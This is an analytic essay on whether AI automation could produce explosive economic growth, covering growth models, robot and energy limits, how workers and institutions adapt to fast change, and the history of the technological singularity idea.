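Davidson calls growth of world product explosive if it exceeds 30% a year. At that rate, according to Coefficient Giving, the funder that published his report, world product would double every two to three years instead of every 20 to 30. That is about ten doublings in a human generation. Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is also highly plausible because growth in population, and therefore in the number of researchers, is slowing. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, estimate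 that widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century is about as likely as not.

In a survey that Davidson discusses, every expert was at least 90% confident that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. However, the survey showed them growth rates only for the twentieth century and did not raise the possibility of advanced AI, so their answers are weak evidence about what would happen if machines could replace labour.

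### How fast AI workers could multiply

A developer can run more AI workers by making its models more efficient or by adding chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that efficiency improves about tenfold a year and that the computing available to run models grows 2.5-fold a year. If nothing else changed, the number of AI workers of a given ability would grow 25-fold a year. At that rate AI research effort doubles every 2.6 months, while human research effort, which grows 4% a year, takes nearly 18 years to double. Measured by doubling time, AI research effort grows about 80 times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a figure of 600 times because they compare the annual percentage increases.

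The efficiency estimate may also be too high. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates of how fast AI algorithms become more efficient and gets about 2.5-fold a year. With the growth in computing included, the number of AI workers would grow about sixfold a year, doubling every four and a half months.

Even the slower rate would transform research once AI can do everything human researchers do. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine starting with 100,000 AI workers as good as human experts, alongside about ten million human researchers. If the number of AI workers grew sixfold a year, they would outnumber the humans in about two and a half years. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort has to roughly double every year to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. In their conservative scenario, it grows fivefold a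 year, which produces more than 300 years' worth of progress in that decade.

### Better software on the same chips

New chips and power stations take years to build, so some researchers ask whether AI could keep improving quickly without them. Tadepalli's model holds chips and human staff fixed. AI progress then feeds back into research by enabling AI to do a larger share of the tasks (capability) and each chip to do more work on them (efficiency).

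Most earlier models combine the two, which implies that enough poor researchers can replace any good one. Tadepalli doubts this, because it would mean that a large enough group of first-year students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, students who cannot do a task don't help with it, however many there are.

Efficiency gains are, in his words, "population growth for AI labor". Without them, greater capability only spreads the same chips over more tasks. Greater efficiency alone also fails, because human staff still have to do the remaining tasks and increasingly hold up the rest. AI progress therefore keeps accelerating only if both

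λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

The first is the condition for a closed loop given earlier, with A now standing for AI technology and η for the gain in efficiency when A improves by 1%. In the second, μ is the percentage fall in the share of tasks that only humans can do for each 1% improvement in A. σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. When σ is zero, the tasks must stay in fixed proportions.

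Tadepalli used recent progress to estimate whether both conditions hold. Each doubling of cumulative research effort has made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and progress would slow down if that figure were below 2. Capability has improved more than three times as fast as the second condition requires. When he allowed for uncertainty in the data, both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are noisy and come from past AI development. Nearly half of the uncertainty comes from the rate of efficiency progress, for which existing estimates differ tenfold.

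The estimate for capability is also weak because it relies on METR's time horizons, and Naam found a large gap between METR's trend and the work that AI does at OpenAI and Google. The model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need to train new AI models and run experiments. A shortage of it could slow progress even if both conditions hold. MacAskill and Moorhouse also see a roughly even chance that software progress would accelerate by itself, but their agreement adds little evidence because both estimates draw on much the same small group of earlier studies.

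### Factories and robots that build more of themselves

Copying AI software takes seconds, but an economy also needs mines, factories and people or robots to work in them. Mines, factories and robots would multiply more slowly than the software, though perhaps still much faster than people.

MacAskill and Moorhouse base their estimates on current building times. High-tech factories and power plants usually take one to three years to build, not counting permit delays, and Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in ten months. If an automated factory can produce another in two years, and three-quarters of factories are doing so at any time, the number of factories grows by 75% every two years. It then doubles about every two and a half years, roughly seven times as fast as the Hutterite population did when it was growing fastest.

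Robots might multiply faster still. A robot that runs around the clock could work about five times as many hours as an employee who earns $50,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it would pay for itself in less than six months, and its owner could then buy a second. Robots would double this quickly only while they are scarce, because competition between them would drive down what each one earns. Robots are also hard to control, and MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the dexterity of today's general-purpose models to an extremely drunk person's. But they suggest far faster doubling is physically possible, since fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week.

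*When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) treats humanoid robots as a population that can grow in two ways. Today people organise the factories, and existing robots do not help to build new ones. In the future, robots might do enough of the mining, manufacturing and assembly to add to their own numbers. This second kind of growth sustains itself only if each robot accounts for more than one new robot before it wears out. A robot that lasts ten years would have to account for more than a tenth of a new robot per year on average. This threshold is the machine equivalent of replacement fertility, and whether robots reach it depends as much on how long they last as on how fast factories can build them.

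There were about 10,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and the United Nations expects 9.66 billion people in 2050. To match that number, robots would have to increase by 73.5% a year for 25 years, doubling every 15 months. Zaccone and colleagues use this rate to show how extreme the idea is, not as a forecast. Their baseline uses a market projection of one billion robots by 2050, which requires 58% growth a year. If people still run the factories after that, there would be about 4 billion robots in 2100, compared with 10.2 billion people. If robots instead start building robots in 2050 and add a net 4% a year to the stock, they would match the human population around 2090.

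These dates are illustrations, because nobody has data on robots building robots. Billions of robots are not impossible in themselves, since the world already has about 1.7 billion motor vehicles. Robots could also matter economically long before they outnumber people, if each one does several people's work.

### Tasks that only people can do

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones stress that rapid progress in some tasks cannot sustain growth if other essential tasks lag behind. Tadepalli's model gives the size of the limit. If AI can do a share α of research tasks, then even with unlimited AI workers, total research cannot exceed

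(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the human staff could do alone. The limit depends heavily on σ.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Most research possible, tasks in fixed proportions (σ = 0) | Most research possible, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 130,000 times |

If the tasks must stay in fixed proportions, automating 90% of research raises its output at most tenfold, and growth slows once research reaches that level. With σ at 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the same automation allows several years of explosive growth. But he took that value from a model of the whole economy, and he considers anything from 0 to 0.83 possible. Much of the disagreement about explosive growth is therefore about the value of σ, which nobody has measured well.

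Experiments are likely to be among the tasks that lag. More AI workers cannot make a drug trial finish sooner if doctors have to follow patients for five years. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance quickly even if medicine does not. They also expect AI to plan better experiments and extract more from existing data, and they think firms would have strong reasons to build more laboratories.

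They also try to account for physical limits by weighting the inputs to research as 70% thinking and 30% laboratories and physical labour. If the physical part does not grow at all, the amount of thinking has to grow about 43% faster to sustain the same pace of progress. This seemingly modest increase depends on the formula's assumption that enough thinking can always make up for missing equipment, which does not hold if σ is below 1. In a footnote they consider a harsher model, in which researchers soon run out of useful work to do in parallel. Even a ten-million-fold increase in research effort then only just produces a century of progress in a decade, and they admit that the case is no longer clear once ideas also get harder to find.

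Technology can improve quickly while AI workers multiply quickly, even though ideas are getting harder to find. The table of doubling times at the start accounts for this difficulty, and it shows technology doubling every 3.2 years when research effort doubles every year. The difficulty matters a great deal to whether progress continues after the supply of chips stops growing, because research effort can then grow only through better software.

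### Energy and materials

*The limits to explosive growth*, a critique from the American think tank FAI, describes the reports by Davidson and by Erdil and Besiroglu as useful thought experiments with limited methods. It cites the historian Ian Morris, who argues that the world lacks the resources for an economy 30 times today's size. Growth at 3.5% a year would reach that size within a century, so his objection applies to ordinary growth too. Coefficient Giving points out that output can also rise when products become more valuable, as phones and laptops do when they improve, even if no one makes more of them.

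Energy eventually sets a limit. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate how long energy use can grow before it equals all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. That level is about 8,600 times present use, or 13 doublings. Energy use would reach it in about 300 years if it grew 3% a year, and in about 60 years if it grew 15% a year. If energy use rose as fast as output in Hanson's model, it would reach that level in 20 years, less than one generation.

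Such a limit would end explosive growth but not prevent it from starting. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that solar panels on less than 2% of the oceans could supply a hundred times the energy people use today. The panels would need about 20 billion tons of copper, roughly three times the known reserves and estimated undiscovered deposits combined. They argue that ordinary rock contains far more copper, at concentrations too low to be worth mining today, and that better technology might use less copper or replace it.

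The electricity supply has so far grown much more slowly than these scenarios require. Using figures for data centres as a whole, Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that AI used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. They put its growth at 15% a year and project that AI will use as much electricity as all other uses combined by about 2050. That date holds only if other use stays flat. If other use keeps growing by 2.9% a year, as total consumption has recently, AI's use will match it in the late 2050s.

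### How much AI research AI already does

Even if machines could do the work, people would have to decide to use them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that advanced AI could transform society, but they expect the speed of that change to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on progress in AI itself. Two of them had earlier compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that countries would lose out by delaying, because a country that waived its permits and built at full speed would soon have most of the world's industry. Only one country would have to do this, but it would have to be large enough to supply its own chips, energy and materials or buy them from slower neighbours.

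AI companies have few such barriers inside their own research departments, so the effects should appear there early. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks of two to four hours that staff gave them, without help. In March the figure was 23%. Success varied a great deal with the type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so part of the improvement may come from people learning what agents are good at. (It could also hide some progress, if they now hand over harder tasks.)

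*OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 workdays of agent labour for every human workday. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, total research effort would be 4.1 times that of the staff alone. With λ at 0.75, progress would be about 2.9 times as fast. The real gain must be smaller, because agents still fail at many tasks and people have to choose the projects and check the results. OpenAI says that humans are still central to AI development, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

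AI labour is not yet cheap. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, and the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. The company's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices. Even so, money and chips currently limit the number of AI workers, although copying the software costs almost nothing.

Nobody can yet say how close AI is to doing AI research without people, because there is no agreed way to measure how much of that research it already does. Tadepalli notes that each leading developer publishes different statistics. Anthropic has gone furthest, dividing its model research into 378 types of task and rating how far AI has taken over each. But it published only the overall shares, so outsiders cannot tell which tasks still need people.

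## How do people and institutions adapt when change is faster than a generation?

People can learn new skills at any age, whereas a population can change its genes only by having children. Even so, much of the adjustment to new technology has come from cohort replacement, in which young people take up different work and gradually replace older workers. Cohort replacement accounts for roughly 40% to 55% of the modern move out of farming, and adults who changed their work account for the rest. When an occupation changes within a few years, replacement is too slow to help much, so people who have already trained must do nearly all of the adjusting.

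### Changes that need births

Babies digest lactose, the sugar in milk, with an enzyme called lactase. Most people make much less lactase after early childhood, so milk upsets many adults' stomachs. Some people carry a genetic variant that keeps them producing lactase for life, a trait called lactase persistence. Milk fats in old pots show that people in north-west Anatolia were dairying by about 6500 BC. The variant first appears in ancient European DNA around 4700 BC and became common only around 1000 BC, some 200 generations after dairying began.

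Suppose carriers of the variant raise 5% more surviving children than other people, a very large advantage for a single variant. While the variant is rare, its share of the gene pool grows by about 5% per generation, so it needs nearly 100 generations, or about 2,600 years, to rise from one gene copy in a thousand to one in ten.

Herders could eat dairy foods before the genetic variant for digesting lactose in adulthood spread, because making milk into cheese or yoghurt removes much of the lactose. A person can learn to make either in a season.

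### Three routes for learning

In 1981, Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman adapted the mathematics of population genetics to skills and customs. Their model has three routes of transmission (Billiard and Alvergne, 2017, *Stochasticity in cultural evolution*). Transmission is vertical when people learn from their parents, oblique when they learn from other members of an older generation, and horizontal when they learn from people their own age. Oblique transmission includes one teacher with many pupils.

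The routes differ greatly in speed. If 1% of a population knows a useful technique, the ratio of people who know it to people who don't has to grow 9,801-fold for 99% to know it, as with the non-shattering wheat plants.

If children learn only from their parents, the technique spreads like a gene, because families who know it have to raise more children than others. If they raise 10% more, the spread takes ln 9,801 / ln 1.1 ≈ 96 generations. If people learn from their peers, the share u who know the technique changes by

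du/dt = c·u(1 − u)

where c is the number of people each person would teach in a year if nobody around them knew the technique yet. The spread then takes 9.19/c years.

| Route | Assumption | Years | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | Families who know the technique raise 10% more children | 2,600 | 96 |
| Oblique | Schools teach every 15-year-old from now on, and people retire at 65 | 50 | 1.9 |
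| Horizontal | Each person teaches one other a year (c = 1) | 9 | 0.3 |

In practice, people learn in all three ways. Ancient toolmakers probably did not just repeat what their parents had taught them, since the artefacts Perreault studied changed quickly even within a generation.

A technique can also disappear by chance, if the few people who know it die before teaching anyone. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman showed that this risk depends on who learns from whom as well as on population size. Billiard and Alvergne note that some researchers reject the claim that larger populations have more complex technology, partly because the models of learning behind it do not match the data.

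### How people left farming

Economists can measure cohort replacement by following people born in the same period from one census to the next. In a chapter written with Bart Hobijn and Todd Schoellman, Vindas Quesada (2019), in *Essays on Economic Growth and Structural Transformation*, splits the change in an industry's share of employment, e, into two parts:

Δe = Σ n̄ₕ·Δeₕ + Σ Δnₕ·ēₕ

Here nₕ is the share of all workers in cohort h, eₕ is the share of that cohort who work in the industry, and a bar marks the average of the two censuses. The first sum measures the change from people switching industries during their lives, and the second measures the change from young cohorts replacing old ones.

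For example, suppose a workforce has four cohorts of equal size. The oldest cohort, where 60% farm, retires, and a new cohort, where 40% farm, replaces it. This lowers farming's share of employment by a quarter of 20 points, or 5 points. If the share who farm also falls by 4 points in each of the three remaining cohorts, the overall share falls by another 3 points. Replacement then accounts for 5 of the 8 points of decline.

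The table gives replacement's share of the actual shifts between farming, manufacturing and services.

| | All shifts | Farming | Manufacturing | Services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1870–2010 | 53% | 71% | 36% | 41% |
| 59 other countries | 53% | 66% | 23% | 48% |

Most of the people who did switch were young. Half of the switching within cohorts happened by age 30 and most of it by 40, according to *Structural Transformation by Cohort* (Schoellman and Hobijn, 2017), an earlier version with 47 countries.

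These figures may overstate how different the young were. A farmer of 55 may want to leave but find it too hard to move house and learn a new trade, and the calculation counts his staying as a cohort effect. *The Human Side of Structural Transformation* (Porzio, Rossi and Santangelo, 2021) estimated the effect of age separately, using data on men aged 25 to 59 in 52 countries. New cohorts accounted for 56% of the move out of farming before this correction and 38% after it. In rich countries, the figure stayed at 59%.

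The share of men in farming fell by an average of 2.11% a year in these countries, so it halved in about 33 years, a little over one generation. If the decline had come only from younger men replacing older ones, halving would have taken 58 years by the first estimate and 88 by the second. In Brazil, many men left farming in mid-career, whereas in Indonesia men mostly stayed in the same sector, and farming shrank because their sons' generation chose other work.

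Schooling helps explain why the young chose differently. Porzio and colleagues found that an extra year of schooling in a cohort was associated with about 10% less farm employment. Mozambique's war of independence disrupted schools between 1964 and 1975, and the children who should have started school then were more likely to farm as adults than the earlier trend implied. After independence, schooling grew faster and the pattern reversed. The war did not make farming more attractive to that age group in particular, so this is fairly good evidence that schooling itself mattered. The speed of cohort replacement therefore depends partly on governments, because they decide what the young learn.

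How well people adapt also depends on foresight. In Vindas Quesada's model, making retraining costlier speeds up the shift between industries, because young people know switching later will be hard and enter the growing industry from the start. This works only if they can tell which industry will grow. When the shift accelerates unexpectedly in the model, so many people enter services that wages there fall for decades, and older service workers suffer most because they have the least time to recover.

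### Do sciences change when their leading figures die?

The physicist Max Planck thought that new scientific truths become accepted because their opponents die and a new generation grows up familiar with the ideas. If he was right, even research would depend on one generation replacing another. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this idea on 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at an average age of 61. They compared each scientist's subfields with similar ones whose leading figures lived on.

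After a scientist died, their collaborators published less in the subfield and other researchers published more. In the working-paper version, Azoulay and colleagues put the average increase among non-collaborators at 8.6%. Many of these non-collaborators came from other fields and drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders had apparently stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge the scientists, not because the scientists controlled grants or journals.

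The 8.6% increase is modest, and most research in these fields went ahead whether or not their leading figures were alive. Azoulay and colleagues note that earlier studies gave little support to the idea that established scientists are slower than newcomers to accept revolutionary theories. The deaths of leading scientists therefore seem to affect which questions a field pursues more than whether it changes. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying the result to fields organised differently, such as pure mathematics, where research teams are very small.

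### Training for conditions nobody has seen

Whitehead, in *Adventures of Ideas* (1933), asked what should happen to education once change outpaces a lifetime. He estimated that before modern science, important new techniques appeared about 500 years apart or more, and he saw practically no advance in western technology between the years 100 and 1400. A rush of inventions came into use between 1780 and 1830. Education, business and political theory had assumed that children would live under much the same conditions as their fathers, and Whitehead believed he was living in the first period when this was false.

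He concluded that training must prepare people for novelty, but acknowledged that "there can be no preparation for the unknown." He proposed teaching people to understand why existing routines work, so that they can judge which new developments will upset those routines. He did not want to abolish routine, since no society can function without it.

His own account doesn't fit his conclusion neatly. He found the principles of technology "singularly" uniform between 1830 and 1890, more than two generations, so change could evidently slow again after a burst. His example of cities also shows how hard it is to foresee change. He argued that telephones, aircraft and electric power had weakened almost every reason for cities to grow, though he declined to predict the future of cities. They have kept growing rapidly since then.

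In 1970, the anthropologist Margaret Mead described how the people we learn from change as the world changes faster. In what she called postfigurative societies, children learn mainly from their elders. In cofigurative ones, both children and adults learn mainly from their peers, as immigrants often do. In prefigurative ones, neither elders nor peers have been through anything similar, so adults have to learn from the young, who are growing up with the new conditions. She compared the adults of her time to immigrants in a country where their children feel at home.

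Mead's categories correspond roughly to oblique, horizontal and reversed oblique transmission. She described them but had no measure of how fast change must be to move a society from one to the next. The last category also depends on the young adapting easily, which they may not do if conditions change again before they finish training.

### Mathematicians in 2026

A doctorate in mathematics takes about five years, and most students begin one because they want to do research. In 2026, AI began solving well-known open problems. Three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from nearly 60 institutions and published the results in October.

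*AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports a survey on whether the probability of staying in academic mathematics had risen or fallen "over the last couple of months". About 70% of respondents said it had fallen and 9% said it had risen. About 77% felt less motivated to do research, and 76% expected a permanent post to be harder to get. Two months is a thirtieth of a five-year doctorate, so many respondents had changed their expectations long before they could finish their training.

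Of the respondents, 55% disliked using AI for research and 31% liked it. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that more than 60% nevertheless paid for AI subscriptions themselves, and about 17% paid $200 a month, mostly for fear of falling behind. This is horizontal transmission under pressure, in which people copy their peers because they compete with them for jobs.

The mathematicians' answers are good evidence of how quickly expectations can change, but weak evidence of how many will leave. The students planned the survey to gather material for a letter to their department about problems with AI, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. A fall from 60% to 55% counts the same as a fall from 60% to 10%, and people who doubt their future often stay. Other shocks can change plans just as fast. Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future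 of science in U.S* (2026) reports that a third of young scientists who were planning academic research careers changed their minds in the spring of 2025, when American policy on research funding and foreign students was tightening.

Better foresight might not have helped students who chose a career in 2021. DeepTech reports that in November the number theorist Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, after about six weeks' work. A month earlier, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had estimated that people and AI together would prove it around 2050. He was wrong by nearly a generation, and those students could hardly have done better.

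If many young mathematicians leave, the field also loses the people who would have taught the next cohort. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that human expertise in mathematics might be lost entirely. He thinks this is unlikely, but only if mathematicians act. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose that departments judge candidates less by their papers and more by talks, discussion, oral examinations and mentoring. A department could adopt such rules within a year, but changing the outlook of faculty who won their own posts mainly by publishing would take much longer.

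### When oversight is slower than computing

Institutions have to keep up with machines as well as with people. Sandberg, in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), points out that speed matters only by comparison, because nobody would notice if everything sped up equally. He describes two growing gaps that arise when computers act faster than people can keep up, which he calls cybernetic when their controllers can't respond in time and ethical when people can't decide in time what the computers should do.

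Something that doubles every T years grows by a factor of 2^(D/T) while a legislature takes D years to respond. If a law takes three years, world product would grow by 0.2% in that time at the farming era's doubling time of 900 years, and by 15% at a doubling time of 15 years. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, which doubles every nine months, would grow 16-fold, so the law would address a situation that no longer existed.

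Sandberg argues that societies usually handle different speeds of change in layers. Constitutions change slowly and constrain laws, which constrain policies and everyday practice. Control fails when people in one layer lose track of the layer below. He thinks this contributed to the financial crisis, because regulators did not understand the new financial products.

One remedy is to automate control. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too sharply, but these respond only to events that somebody described in advance. Another remedy is to slow the machines down, for instance by delaying trades. An exchange can do this because one body sets its rules, but Sandberg doubts that anyone can control the growth of technology in general. He also suggests funding risk-reducing technologies so that they arrive before the dangerous ones.

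The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is about 17 million lines of computer code, is a harmless example of such a gap. A proof-checking program has verified every line, but people have not yet worked out how the argument works. Someone who read a line every ten seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would need about 24 years to finish. Mathematicians will presumably look for the main ideas instead, but they will still need far longer than the computer did.

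Sandberg also describes a "change budget", the amount of change a person or organisation can absorb in a given time without losing its identity. The idea is plausible, since gradual reforms often succeed where sudden ones fail. But he gives no way to measure the budget, so nobody can tell in advance whether an institution will exceed it.

### How well have adults adapted before?

Adults have lived through rapid change before, above all since 1900. Someone born that year could have grown up with horses and oil lamps and owned a car and a television by 60. The first computer engineers had to retrain in mid-career. In the American census data, people who switched during their working lives account for 64% of the shifts in manufacturing and 59% of those in services. Mead found that the Manus people of New Guinea transformed their way of life between 1928, when she first studied them, and 1953.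 Many of the people who made the change had been children or young adults on her first visit.

This record shows that people are more adaptable than a strict theory of cohort replacement predicts. However, using a television takes much less effort than learning a new occupation, and most of the people who changed industry did so while young. Retraining becomes less worthwhile with age. Two years of retraining at 25 leaves 38 years to use the new skills before retiring at 65, while the same retraining at 55 leaves eight.

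Earlier workers also had more time. If careers last 45 years and workers are spread evenly by age, about 2.2% of an occupation's original workforce retires each year. With no new entrants, retirements alone halve the occupation in a little over 22 years, without anyone having to leave mid-career. Farm employment took longer than that to halve in the countries Porzio and colleagues studied, so older farmers could often stay until they retired while their children found other work.

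If an occupation halves in five years, retirements can account for only 11% of the original workforce. Even if the occupation takes on no young people, another 39% have to leave in mid-career, which is nearly four-fifths of all departures. Skills can also become outdated in an occupation that stays the same size. If the skills changed completely every ten years and retraining took two years, people would spend a fifth of their working lives in training.

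## Is a change in the rate of change a new kind of event?

Growth sped up with farming and again with industry, so a change in the rate of change is not new in itself. People who expect the next one to differ in kind usually argue either that change may outrun something in human life that cannot speed up, such as the time it takes to raise a child, or that nonhuman minds may begin to produce the change. The argument about minds is stronger, and it depends less on speed than it appears to in popular versions.

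### The source of the idea

In *John von Neumann*, a tribute published a year after the mathematician's death, his friend Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and how history seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity", after which human affairs could not go on as before. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly, often because its value becomes infinite.

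This passage is weak evidence of what von Neumann believed. Ulam was paraphrasing a single conversation, and he admitted in a letter to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer that he had written the first draft of the article in haste (Ulam, 1957). The passage doesn't mention thinking machines. Just before it, Ulam describes von Neumann's worry that people might come to value abstract science less.

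The mathematical term is ambiguous too. A hyperbola goes to infinity at its singularity, but near an essential singularity a function does not settle towards any one value. For example, as z approaches zero, e^(1/z) grows without limit from above but tends to zero from below. Von Neumann certainly knew the difference, but Ulam's sentence does not show whether he intended the distinction.

The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in 1965 that *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993) quotes. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth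 century, but nobody did. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* divides his loop into better software, better chip technology and greater chip production.

Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, made "singularity" the usual name for this. He wrote in 1993 that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Others soon used the word more loosely. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings, including the point when progress begins to slow down. Only one involves infinite progress, and Sandberg found few people, if any, who thought that plausible.

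### What the curves can show

A growth curve by itself gives no reason to expect a new kind of event. If a quantity y grows exponentially at a rate r, then after a further τ years it is

y(t + τ) = e^(rτ)·y(t)

When a quantity grows by a constant percentage each year, its curve from any date onwards is the curve from any other date multiplied by a constant. At 2% a year, the quantity doubles every 35 years, so people in every 35-year period could truthfully say that theirs had seen as much growth as all of previous history. The sharp bend that graphs of such growth often show just before the present depends on the scale of the axes.

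Hyperbolic growth has the same property if one measures time by the years left, u, until the singularity:

y(ku) = k^(−1/B)·y(u)

With B at 1, y doubles whenever the time left before the singularity halves. On von Foerster and colleagues' population curve, about 2,000 years were left in the year 27, so the next doubling would take about 1,000 years. In 1827, 200 years were left, so the next doubling would take about 100. The singularity is the only special date on the curve, and the infinite value there shows only that the formula has failed.

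Sandberg quotes Johansen and Sornette, who think that such a failure signals a "fundamental and abrupt change of regime" in the real process. World population did change regime when births stopped rising with income. But the change was slow, since more than a century passed between the first lasting fall in Swedish births and the year when world population dropped below von Foerster's curve. It also slowed growth, whereas people usually expect a singularity to speed it up. The formula's infinite value was a good reason to expect some change, but it couldn't be used to predict what the change would be or how long it would take.

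Some economists go further and reject any formula that leads to infinity. If knowledge X grows according to dX/dt = gX^φ, it reaches infinity at a finite date when φ is above 1, and it starts from nothing at a finite date in the past when φ is below 1. A paper that Sandberg discusses finds both outcomes implausible and concludes that φ must be exactly 1, which gives exponential growth. Sandberg replies that a formula can describe growth well for a long time and then stop applying, so what it implies at the end is not a reason to reject it.

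The argument that every point on a growth curve is like every other holds only while the curve's constants stay the same. A lasting change in those constants would set one date apart from the rest, and there is some evidence of such a change. Yakovenko finds a break in population growth around 1700, and world product in 1820 was higher than Roodman's smooth curve could easily explain. If those breaks are real, the argument is still correct as mathematics, but it does not settle whether history contains changes of kind.

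### Farming and industry as precedents

Hanson estimates that farming and industry each raised the growth rate more than a hundredfold, so another such rise would at least be a known kind of event. The statistician Cosma Shalizi goes further in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), where he argues that the singularity has already happened, in the long nineteenth century, and was over by the end of 1918. He finds everything people expect of it in the industrial past, including unpredictable exponential growth in technology, a disorienting change in how people lived and thought, and the conquest of distance. He also counts markets and bureaucracies as vast inhuman systems for processing information, though he says they are not intelligent in the way people are.

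Shalizi calls this a "semi-crank pet notion", and the 1918 date is its weakest part. World product grew about three times as fast in the quarter-century after 1950 as in the second half of the nineteenth century, and the world became mostly urban, by national definitions, only around 2007. For most people, then, the transformation he describes came after 1918. DeLong (2017), an economist who estimated world product back to prehistory, agrees in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, “The Singularity Is in Our Past”* that the singularity is past but thinks it took much longer. He describes one stage from 1750 to 1870 that opened up the possibilities and another from 1870 to 2010 that set the patterns. Together they last almost ten generations, which is a long time for a single event.

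Others use the same precedents to argue that people will cope. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, writes that no past transition was a strict singularity, because new norms and institutions eventually made each disruption governable. The record supports this only for the societies that survived. In Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues' model of eastern Iberia, the foragers were gone about 13 generations after the count begins. The institutions that governed industry also had decades to develop, because world product took at least 41 years to double until the twentieth century. A transition that doubled output every year or two would allow far less time.

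The size of the next rise is even less certain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who puts little weight on the pattern, notes in *Superintelligence* that a jump as large as the earlier two would make the world economy double about every two weeks. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* starts from a version of Hanson's estimates with a 250-fold rise for farming and a 60-fold rise for industry, and supposes that each rise is a quarter the size of the one before. The next rise is then 15-fold, which shortens a doubling time of 15 years to one year. Both the assumption that the rises shrink, which is based on only two numbers, and the assumption that they stay the same size are guesses, and they give doubling times that differ about 26-fold.

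An event of a familiar kind can also bring something unprecedented. Farming had already changed how people lived when the first cities appeared, but nobody had lived in a city before. We could therefore call the next acceleration "another industrial revolution" and still not know what it would contain.

A fairly clear test could show that the argument from precedent is wrong. An IMF article (2025) points out that 200 years of new technology have not led to ever-rising unemployment. In his 1998 replies to critics, Vinge names lasting technological unemployment, as distinct from jobs moving to new sectors, as a sign that his singularity is under way. If output kept rising for decades while demand for human work fell in every sector, the industrial past would no longer be a good guide.

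### Crossing a fixed human time

A growth curve has no special dates of its own, but comparing its doubling time with a fixed period, such as a human generation, can produce one. On von Foerster's curve, the doubling time falls below a 27-year generation in 1973. Growth at a constant rate never crosses that threshold, because its doubling time doesn't change. If the kind of change depends on whether the doubling time is longer or shorter than a generation, acceleration matters because it can shorten the doubling time enough to change the kind.

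The middle of the twentieth century is a good test because world product then began to double in less than a generation and, for about two decades, grew faster than the reproductive ceiling. People could certainly see much more growth in a lifetime than before. Bostrom remarks that earlier observers might have found it preposterous for the economy to double several times within one lifespan. Someone born in 1941 had seen world product double four times by the age of 78, whereas at the farming era's average rate it grew by about 6% over a 70-year life.

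Little else happened when growth crossed the ceiling. Incomes had already been rising since the nineteenth century. By one measure, growth fell back below the ceiling after 1970, but the Malthusian economy did not return. If crossing the ceiling had changed the kind of economy people lived in, crossing back should have had some visible effect, unless the change was irreversible. Small families could have made it irreversible, but they had begun to spread long before the crossing.

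Ordinary life may even have changed less after the 1950s. A discussion under Fabius Maximus' *Prepare for the next singularity. It will change everything* compares the gunfighter Bat Masterson with a housewife from a television series set in 1957. Masterson was born on a primitive farm in 1853 and died in 1921 in a New York with cars, telephones and electric power. The housewife could supposedly adapt easily to a home of 2017. This comparison is only an impression and understates the effect of the internet, but it does not suggest that a new kind of history began in the 1950s.

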